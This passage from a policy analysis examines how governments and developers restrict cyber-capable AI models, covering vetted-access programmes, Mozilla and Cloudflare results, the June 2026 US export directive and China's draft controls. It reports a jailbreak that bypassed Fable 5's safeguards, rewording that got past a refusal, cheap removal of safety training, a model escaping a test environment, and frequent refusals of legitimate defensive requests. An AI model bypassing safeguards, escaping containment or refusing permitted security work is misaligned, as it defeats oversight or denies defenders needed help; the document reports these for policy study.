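Developers also set thresholds based on capability. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels for dangerous abilities. A model that reached "High" needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. Capability thresholds are closer to the concern than a count of operations, because they would cover a small model that could break into a power company and exclude a huge one that could not.

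It is difficult to decide whether a model has reached the level. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity concerns attacks on hardened, real-world systems, but the company cannot lawfully test a model by attacking systems such as power stations, so it has to judge from tests on substitutes. GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on these tests. It beat AISI's undefended Zero Energy network but none of Irregular's hardest challenges.

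OpenAI reasonably concluded from mixed evidence that it could not rule out the "Critical" level. The effect of such uncertainty depends on the burden of proof. It leads to caution if a developer must take precautions unless it can rule a level out, but favours release if the developer must act only once the evidence shows that a model has reached the level.

But OpenAI wrote the definition, decided how close Astra was to meeting it and judged whether the precautions were enough for release, while it stood to lose sales from any delay. Even an honest developer can find it easier to doubt an inconvenient test result than a convenient one.

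Developers can also have an incentive to overstate the danger, because a frightening rating can advertise how capable a model is. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some announcements about the dangers of frontier models amount to spreading "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt" in an industry that needs enormous investment. So outsiders cannot correct the ratings just by assuming that developers understate the danger. SB 53, a state law, only partly helps, because it requires large developers to publish and follow their thresholds but lets each developer choose its own.

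### A public number or a secret test

Governments can also measure capability themselves. President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary review uses a classified benchmark of cyber ability to determine which models count as "covered frontier models", according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*.

Errors in the numerical threshold are easy to see. It excludes Kimi K3 but would cover an enormous translation model that could not write an exploit. Anyone can point this out and ask legislators to change the threshold, although the history of 10^26 suggests that they may take years. Developers can also avoid coverage by staying just below the threshold.

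A secret test measures the dangerous ability directly, officials can revise it quickly as attacks change, and developers have a harder time designing a model to score just below the threshold. But the test can miss the ability if testers spend too little, use poor supporting software or leave safeguards on. If Kimi K3's true success rate on the simulated network is 10%, a tester who runs the attack three times has a 73% chance of seeing no success. Outside researchers cannot find such a mistake when the test is classified, and a company's competitors cannot tell whether officials left its model out because it was weak or because the company had friends in government.

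Under SB 53, California's reviewers must consider whether developers can know before training that a definition will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A secret test does badly on all three. Knowing before training matters for security as well as convenience, because officials can test a model only once its weights exist, and by then someone could steal them.

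It is probably better to use both a compute threshold and capability tests. A public compute threshold can determine which developers must notify the government and submit to testing, and the test results can determine whether any restrictions follow. Executive Order 14110 partly did this by requiring developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report safety test results, including results on finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. If a model crosses the threshold but proves harmless, its developer would have to complete the paperwork and testing but could keep its foreign customers.

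This still leaves out capable models below the threshold, so lawmakers can identify the largest models fairly well but the most dangerous ones only roughly. Testing institutes can fill part of the gap by choosing which models to test. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the full weights. A 10^26 threshold would not have covered the model. Neither government had authority over the Chinese company's decision to release the weights.

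## Access limited to vetted users

Under vetted access, a developer supplies a model, or a version of it with fewer safeguards, only to users it has checked. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this by contract. No law requires them to, just as none requires American sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers, though many do. The case for controlling such models like weapons assumes that those who hold a capability can keep it from others and that restricting it hinders attackers more than defenders, and these programmes test both assumptions.

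### Who gets in and on what terms

Anthropic chose the first users itself. Project Glasswing, launched with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, began with about 50 organisations. Its launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic looked for organisations where an attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

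Anthropic also runs a programme that security workers can apply to join. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, which have included Mythos models since October. Glasswing members move to the highest tier without new approval for current models. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it opens |
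| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
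| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, plus models trained for security work |

Users can have a model review code or repair a known flaw without joining either programme. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, even for users in the top tier.

To get Defense Access, an organisation must give Anthropic its legal name, address and registration number, describe its security work, and attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow API keys for Defense Access. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of professional testing. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every Specialized Access application.

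OpenAI asks individuals for a government identity document, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also sign in with a physical security key, a small device that stores a secret nobody can copy. Organisations go through a separate review. Approval takes effect only when an administrator enables it for particular users or projects. OpenAI requires a further approval for its GPT-6 Cyber model.

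Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in its programme so that it can look for misuse. But organisations with an exemption from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without retention. Anthropic has not yet opened the programme to most customers on Amazon's Bedrock, because Bedrock does not support human review of automated warnings. OpenAI's approval does not include zero data retention, which it treats separately.

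Either company can end access when it likes. OpenAI's contract lets it suspend a customer at its sole discretion and without a refund. If someone misuses the customer's credentials, the contract makes the customer pay for third parties' losses. Individuals lose approval if they switch off the required account security. OpenAI once removed access from some individual accounts after correcting a fault in its verification process, and asked their owners to apply again.

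### Three applicants

Suppose the company behind PrintDesk, the hospital printing program, has forty employees and one security engineer. It applies for Defense Access, which Anthropic aims to decide on in two days. Anthropic can confirm from the registration number that the company exists, and from its website that it sells to hospitals. If approved, the company can use the model to test whether the missing length check is a real vulnerability. To write exploits, it would need Red Team Access, which requires an in-house team to show something like a current security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has paid outsiders for at least a year. A company this small may have neither. The checks are also unlikely to reveal an intruder who already controls the engineer's laptop, because the company vouches for its own security.

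A freelance researcher who looks for bugs in hospital software can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. A passport and a live selfie confirm the researcher's identity, but not who else is paying for the results. Neither company admits individuals to its higher tiers, whatever their record. Anthropic's approval covers independent bug hunting but not work for clients.

The third applicant is a security-testing firm in Singapore whose parent company is in China. It has real clients and a recognised testing accreditation, so it can produce the evidence Anthropic asks of testing firms for Red Team Access. In October Anthropic said it may refuse an applicant because of the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel the customer to hand it over. Reviewers who trace the parent can refuse the firm on those grounds. But Anthropic does not include ownership records in the documents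 it tells applicants to prepare, and a chain of holding companies can hide a parent even from a reviewer who looks for one. The Atlantic Council has described this way of getting around controls on AI.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity document and selfie | Whether the applicant is the person named | Whom that person works for |
| Business registration | Whether the company exists, and for how long | Often, who ultimately controls it |
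| Certificates and past bug reports | Skill and a history of legitimate work | What the applicant will do next |
| Attested security controls | What the company has promised | Whether it does what it promised |
| Physical security key | Whether the person signing in holds the key | Whether that person passes on other people's requests |
| Stored requests | Known attack techniques, unusual volume | The purpose of an ordinary-looking request |

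Refusing every foreign-owned firm would keep out the Singapore company, but it would also keep out many honest testers who protect hospitals outside the United States. It would not stop a corrupt employee at an American firm.

### Resale and other leaks

Britain's NCSC found that some attackers were getting model access from illegal resellers. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to pass on vetted access without approval, and some of their technical rules make it harder to do so. Someone who buys a stolen password cannot use it without the physical key. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from internet addresses the customer has registered. If an organisation exceeds its seat limit in one of Anthropic's upper tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within it.

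None of this stops a customer from relaying a buyer's requests through its own approved computers. To the developer, the requests would look like security work by a busy customer. Stored requests might expose the scheme if the buyer is careless, but not if the customer is exempt from retention. Liability for damage should deter an established testing firm, which has money and a reputation to lose, much more than a shell company.

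Anthropic has also tried to give people the model's results without giving them access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and return only a defined output, such as a suggested patch, so users cannot ask for an exploit. This control is stronger than an identity check because it does not depend on the customer's honesty, although a detailed description of a flaw can still help an attacker.

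OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse. Neither company reports alongside its terms how many impostors it has caught, so outsiders cannot measure how well the checks work. The checks probably keep out most casual criminals, who have easier options, and leave a record when a known customer misbehaves. They are much weaker against a state that can buy or set up a real testing firm. The first premise therefore holds for most attackers but not for the most capable ones.

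### What defenders found

The harm from excluding defenders depends on how much the models help those who have access. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published the clearest results. It fixed 271 security bugs found with Mythos Preview in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

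Critics doubted that Claude had found 271 Firefox vulnerabilities because the official advisory credited it with only three CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* inferred that many of the bugs were probably minor. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers* calculated that the claimed number was more than 90 times what the advisory supported. Mozilla replied that it groups bugs found by its own staff under a few shared entries, and that three such entries in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. The three CVEs credited to Claude came from a separate, earlier batch that Anthropic had reported.

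That answers the complaint about the count. But Mozilla bases a high rating on the type of crash, generally without building an exploit, so the rating does not mean that anyone could have used the bug to break into Firefox.

Cloudflare, which runs network services for millions of websites, tried Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) praises the model's ability to combine minor bugs into a working attack. But when Cloudflare let the model write patches, a few fixed the original bug and broke something else.

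Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about the first month. It did not publish how many the partners had confirmed independently or fixed. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called this kind of "trust us" reporting a big problem. Anthropic cites coordinated disclosure, which justifies withholding details of individual flaws but not the number that partners have fixed.

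Anthropic gives much fuller figures for its own scans of open-source software. Its dashboard, as of November 2, breaks them down by stage (Anthropic, 2026).

| | Found | Confirmed | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mozilla, Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | 271 |
| Cloudflare, by May | 2,000 | No separate count | No count |
| All Glasswing partners, by May | Over 10,000 high or critical | No separate count | No count |
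| Anthropic's open-source scans | 37,966 candidates | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | 629 of 5,087 reported |

Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the open-source findings they checked. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings it considers most serious. A confirmed finding may also be one that someone had already reported, or one that the maintainer will never fix because it poses no practical danger. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the outside check.

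*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives a harsher count, based on Anthropic's public ledger in September, of 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities. The 0.8% figure is unfair because most of the findings were candidates that nobody had yet reported, and a maintainer cannot fix an unreported flaw. Garrity also noticed that the dashboard listed 421 fixes, more than twice as many as the ledger. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic lowered three totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates.

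Garrity's best evidence is that Claude rated flaws as more severe than the maintainers did. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If the partners' count of 10,000 serious flaws rests partly on Claude's ratings, the true number could be a good deal lower.

### Why patching lags behind

By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source vulnerabilities, and maintainers had patched 97 of them (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, as quoted by Coopersmith, 2026). By November 2, the figures were 5,087 and 629. Maintainers had patched 532 in 164 days, or about three a day. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken and Anthropic misses some fixes. But by May, several overloaded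 maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

Mozilla avoided such a backlog by putting over 100 people to work on the code. Other companies have also fixed their own software quickly. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, who have to understand a stranger's report before they can start.

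Supporters of restriction can argue that the backlog supports their case, since a model that finds more bugs does little for a maintainer who cannot fix the ones already reported, while an attacker may need only one unpatched flaw. This is a good argument for delay, but it holds only until comparable models are available elsewhere, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have them within 6 to 12 months. On current figures, maintainers will still have thousands of Anthropic's reports to deal with when that period ends.

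### What exclusion costs defenders

Defenders outside the programmes can still find serious flaws with the models available to them. Cloudflare found that other frontier models caught a fair number of the same bugs as Mythos Preview, but often stopped before working out how to exploit them. Mozilla had already found serious flaws with Opus 4.6, a public model. The restrictions therefore mostly withhold the ability to build attacks, which many repairs don't require but professional testers use routinely.

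The gap is large for that advanced work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for things like exploit chains and ways around a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in the Red tier, completed 95.0% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% in the Blue tier, where OpenAI removed the outer filters but the model itself still refused. OpenAI wrote the test around requests that its safeguards are meant to stop, so the figures do not show how often the models refuse ordinary defensive work. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. Vetted users can also meet refusals. Cloudflare's version of Mythos Preview lacked the extra safeguards of public models, yet it sometimes refused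 legitimate research and then agreed when Cloudflare reworded the request.

Many small organisations would find it harder to use a restricted model than to get approved for it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations" that rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. Some of them had reasonably assumed that they were not worth attacking. Murphy and Stone argue that AI makes this assumption less safe because each attack becomes cheaper, and that it also shortens the time they have to install a fix. A rural hospital with two computer technicians would gain little from a Mythos account, because nobody there has time to read the results.

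Such a hospital can still benefit if its suppliers use the models and it installs their updates. It can also hire a security firm. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose staff use Claude on customers' behalf and hand over only the finished work, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar scheme for partners such as Accenture. These options are reasonable for organisations that can pay, but they do less for volunteer maintainers. Maintainers can apply for Defense Access on a paid plan, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million for open-source security, but that money comes as credits for using Claude, which do not pay maintainers for their time.

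American companies and officials can decide whether foreign governments get access. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and the US government takes part in every review for Anthropic's top tier. During the export dispute in June, the government's exemption for trusted partners restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A foreign hospital system that had planned its defences around the model could not have relied on being included.

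The second premise probably holds for now, though only narrowly. Restriction keeps attackers from using the models that are best at turning flaws into attacks, but it also prevents defenders from doing some advanced testing. The balance would shift against restriction if attackers got equally good open-weight models while legitimate testers were still waiting for approval. Anthropic already warns that demand has pushed Red Team reviews past their two-week target.

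The companies' power to choose who gets access is harder to defend. When access is scarce, it makes sense to rank organisations by how many people an attack would affect, but this favours large firms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all launch partners, and they also sell access to Anthropic's models. Someone has to decide, and a developer can do so faster than a new public agency could. But rejected applicants have little recourse, whereas even the NSA's review of cryptography papers in 1981 allowed appeals. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days, while OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity check or explain it.

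## Export controls on hosted models and published weights

Anthropic and OpenAI normally decide which customers may use their strongest models. In June 2026 the US government overrode Anthropic's decision for two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by restricting access under export law, even though customers never receive the weights of either model. China's October proposal, by contrast, would require licences to transfer the weights of its strongest models abroad but would not restrict foreigners from using those models online.

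### The June directive and its withdrawal

Fable 5 was on general sale, with safeguards meant to stop it from helping attackers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that a US company told senior officials about a jailbreak, in which researchers had bypassed the safeguards and reached abilities such as discovering zero-days and writing working exploits. The company was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

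On June 12 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a signed letter that it needed a licence to supply either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not mention Fable 5, which stayed offline. Four days later the government withdrew the directive, but accounts differ on how completely. Digital Policy Alert records a revocation, and the Associated Press report *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, carried by KSL, says the restrictions "were later lifted". S&P Global (2026) describes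 a partial reversal after about two and a half weeks of negotiation. Neither news report explains which part of the directive, if any, remained in force, or what Anthropic agreed to in return.

### Two accounts of the risk

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the positions of the government and Anthropic. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gives the government's version. He says that a partner trusted by both sides demonstrated the jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly used export control as a last resort. Sacks described what the jailbreak made possible as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

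Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of the model's spread and "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US testing institute.

Anthropic says the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities. It adds that the government knew about them before Fable's release, and that the problem also existed in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says it should do so under a law with a fair and transparent process.

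The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Attackers and defenders can send identical requests, so the officials could have been right to worry about one that looked harmless. They would still need to show that the jailbreak gave attackers something unavailable from GPT-5.5. If it did not, the directive removed two useful models without keeping much from attackers.

Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the June directive. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the directive. These events make it more important that the government publish its technical reasons, but they don't show that the reasons were bad.

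### How an "is informed" letter works

Most export controls appear in published rules, but BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to notify one company privately that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. Kessler told the committee that such letters also don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

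Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says BIS normally uses letters like the one it sent Anthropic to tell American chip companies that they need a licence to sell to particular Chinese customers who may be involved in weapons programmes. A broader public rule often follows. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign person in the world.

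The main argument for such a letter is speed. If a jailbreak lets anyone build exploits, a rule that takes six months to write would come too late. But a private letter gives other developers no threshold to stay below and no list of problems to fix. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy this way. Mayer Brown suggests a middle course that would apply the same rule to all developers. BIS would identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the main list.

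### Three steps in the legal theory

The directive was lawful only if the models were covered by export law, giving a foreigner access to them counted as an export, and the provisions that Commerce cited applied to all foreign nationals.

The first step depends on the meaning of "technology". The export regulations define it as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a blueprint for a centrifuge. Mayer Brown notes that the letter does not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos is required. The January 2025 rule had put some model weights on the control list, but BIS stopped enforcing it that May. A model does not have to be listed, because BIS can use these letters for unlisted items too. But this was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

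The second step is harder for the government. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled source code to a German engineer in San Francisco would count as exporting it to Germany. But an engineer who only types a question into Fable and reads the answer never sees the weights, the architecture or the code.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is not a release. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "potential access" to technology does not reveal it, and that even seeing an item briefly may not count as a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export. Those opinions were still on its website in June.

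The government's best reply is that users could copy a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that computers run. People can sometimes work out the source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes it. This comparison is a good answer to the government for foreigners inside the United States. For users abroad, the government would instead have to show that Anthropic had sent the model out of the country, although its weights had not moved.

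Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers may themselves be controlled technology. If a foreign user asks for a working attack on PrintDesk, the reply could contain information for developing intrusion software, which US rules control with exceptions for defenders. The user clearly receives the reply, but the letter covered the models as a whole, including ordinary uses such as help with spreadsheets. To justify a complete ban on this ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides dispute.

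| What the government controls | Does export law cover it? | Whom the control reaches | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Probably | Foreign employees who handle them | Excludes people who could fix the model |
| Dangerous outputs | Arguably | Foreign users who ask for them | Someone has to judge each answer |
| Access to the running model | Doubtful | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use as a service |

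The third step concerns who was covered. Commerce cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which applies to military-intelligence users and uses in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS could reasonably believe that Chinese or Russian military intelligence wanted these models. But a licence requirement for a Canadian accountant needs a different basis, and Commerce did not explain in its letter which military-intelligence use the requirement was meant to prevent.

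Commerce also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This is a better basis for a worldwide control because it does not depend on a military-intelligence user in a listed country. But the government still has to show that access is an export.

Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The legal theory looks strongest for the weights, which hardly any customer could have obtained, and weakest for ordinary users inside the United States.

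Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. The Treasury has used its emergency powers to bar some cloud services to Russia, so it has treated a remote service as something it can restrict. But sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

### The lawsuit and the bill in Congress

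On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that Fable and its outputs were informational materials. The government withdrew the directive a week later. The withdrawal may have made the case moot, as new encryption rules did in Daniel Bernstein's case, and a court that dismisses a case as moot does not rule on the plaintiff's arguments.

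The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority. It would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. The Senate had not passed it by November 17, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

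Critics of the directive treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power in June. The inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has. The bill's sponsors were also mainly concerned with Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres. If enacted, the bill would largely settle whether access counts, but BIS would still need to establish that a model is a controlled item.

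### China's draft list

China's draft of October 16 would add 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of controlled exports. Six would be prohibited, and the other 17 would be restricted, so exporting them would require a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists them all. The prohibited group includes AI that generates malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if it meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It also includes large models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category.

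The restricted group includes AI that helps find vulnerabilities and exceeds certain benchmarks. The draft therefore treats finding flaws more leniently than writing attacks. This distinction is reasonable in principle, but one general model can do both. The restricted group also covers the core technology of the largest or best models, including their weights, source code and architecture.

The rules for a restricted model depend on how it goes abroad:

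| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Answers foreign users through an API, website or app | No licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | No licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence expected |
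| Shares weights that are already public | No licence |

China's draft therefore treats access as BIS did until June. A foreigner who uses a hosted model receives a service, and an export happens only when the technology itself is transferred. This rule is easier to enforce than the American directive, because a developer knows when it hands over a file but may not know a user's nationality. The rule does not cover a foreign attacker who uses the developer's API, so the developer would have to catch the attacker itself.

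China's proposed export controls are surprisingly lenient on published weights. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the commerce ministry wants to support open-source development and would grant such exports an automatic licence upon registration. Technology that is already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk points out that this exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. But the automatic licence applies only to restricted technology, so a new model that fell under the malicious-code entry could not use it.

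Part of the announcement took effect immediately, on October 16, and requires Chinese companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. The duty covers selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad or passing control of it to a foreign owner, and includes exports already under way. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives licensing model weights as an example. Registration lets the ministry learn who is exporting what before it decides what to restrict. It is not an approval process, and companies judge for themselves whether they must register.

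DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, registered within days. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports, citing an account linked to state television, that both completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Comments on the draft closed on November 15. Akin still described the draft as a proposal on November 20, and no final list had appeared by the start of December.

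### Changes in Chinese releases

Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and that Moonshot AI took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These recent models are also better at defensive work. Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the full version's weights.

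The draft probably explains only part of this. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) dates Kimi K3.1 Pro to October, so Moonshot may have prepared it before anyone outside government saw the draft. Z.AI reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August. Alibaba could also have commercial reasons for keeping its best model to itself.

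Removing material about attacks from the training data is more durable than refusal training, which a user can undo cheaply. Gomes cites an experiment that undid a model's safety training with ten examples and less than $0.20. Restoring a missing skill takes more data and expertise because an attacker has to teach it to the model again. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, calls removing the material a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness. The method also cannot affect copies of Kimi K3, which anyone has been able to download since July 27.

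### How close open-weight models are

Restricting Fable and Mythos helps only if attackers cannot soon get an equivalent. The best direct comparison is the July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 by the British and American testing institutes, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on ExploitBench, 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 32% | Well above 32% |
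| Flaws on which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The previous best open-weight model had scored 24% on ExploitBench, so K3 was a clear improvement. However, K3's aggregate cyber score is based on this benchmark alone, so it is very uncertain.

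The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison overstates the advantage those models give an attacker who uses them as an ordinary customer. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, and its users can remove them. An attacker may get more practical help from a weaker model that never refuses than from a stronger one that usually refuses.

The lag depends a good deal on the task. K3 completed an attack on a weakly defended network about three months after Mythos Preview first did so in a British test, but it never achieved code execution on the browser flaws. By July, attackers had an equivalent to Mythos Preview for targets that use default passwords, but not for breaking into an up-to-date browser.

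Later evidence shows that open models are dangerous, but it includes no new measurement of how far they lag behind closed models. Ding and Anderson report that K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, although it did not try to attack other companies. In October the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Closed models have meanwhile moved ahead, beating the much harder Zero Energy network. If open models match them during 2027, as Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects, the lag will be roughly a year or less.

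So the fourth premise, that those denied a model cannot soon get an equivalent, is already false for attacks on poorly defended networks. It is still true for the most advanced exploits, but probably only for months.

### Why published weights escape, and what governments can still control

US export rules generally exempt published software, so once anyone can download a set of weights, BIS has no particular recipient to license. The US government could try to stop an American developer before publication, but it would face the free-speech objections that courts raised to licensing encryption code. US law also has little power over a Chinese company that publishes weights from China.

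Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The clearest example is the chips that developers need to train the next model. Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best American chips, but many rented them in data centres elsewhere in Asia.

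BIS closed much of this gap in November 2026. It didn't need the Remote Access Security Act because it controlled the chips rather than the remote service. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The licence requirement also applies to chips already installed if the data centre starts to use them this way.

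Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers computing used to train models that are then supplied to restricted companies. Without this provision, a Chinese developer could have hired a Singaporean firm to do the training.

According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Z.AI's GLM-5.5, due in November, may slip into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing. The actual loss may be smaller because existing operators have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, and BIS will judge requests case by case. Z.AI and DeepSeek are also working with Huawei to train models on Chinese chips.

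Hosts can also look for signs of distillation and cut off the accounts involved. Anthropic said in September that it had done this to several Chinese developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects such measures to slow updates to existing models first, because developers use other models' outputs mainly after the initial training. Limits on computing power would affect the next generation of models more. Cloud companies that offer open-weight models can refuse suspicious customers, who would then have to use copies elsewhere.

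Governments can also blacklist developers. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the United States would almost certainly add some Chinese technology companies to its Entity List. A listed developer could lose suppliers and customers, but the listing would not remove weights it had already published.

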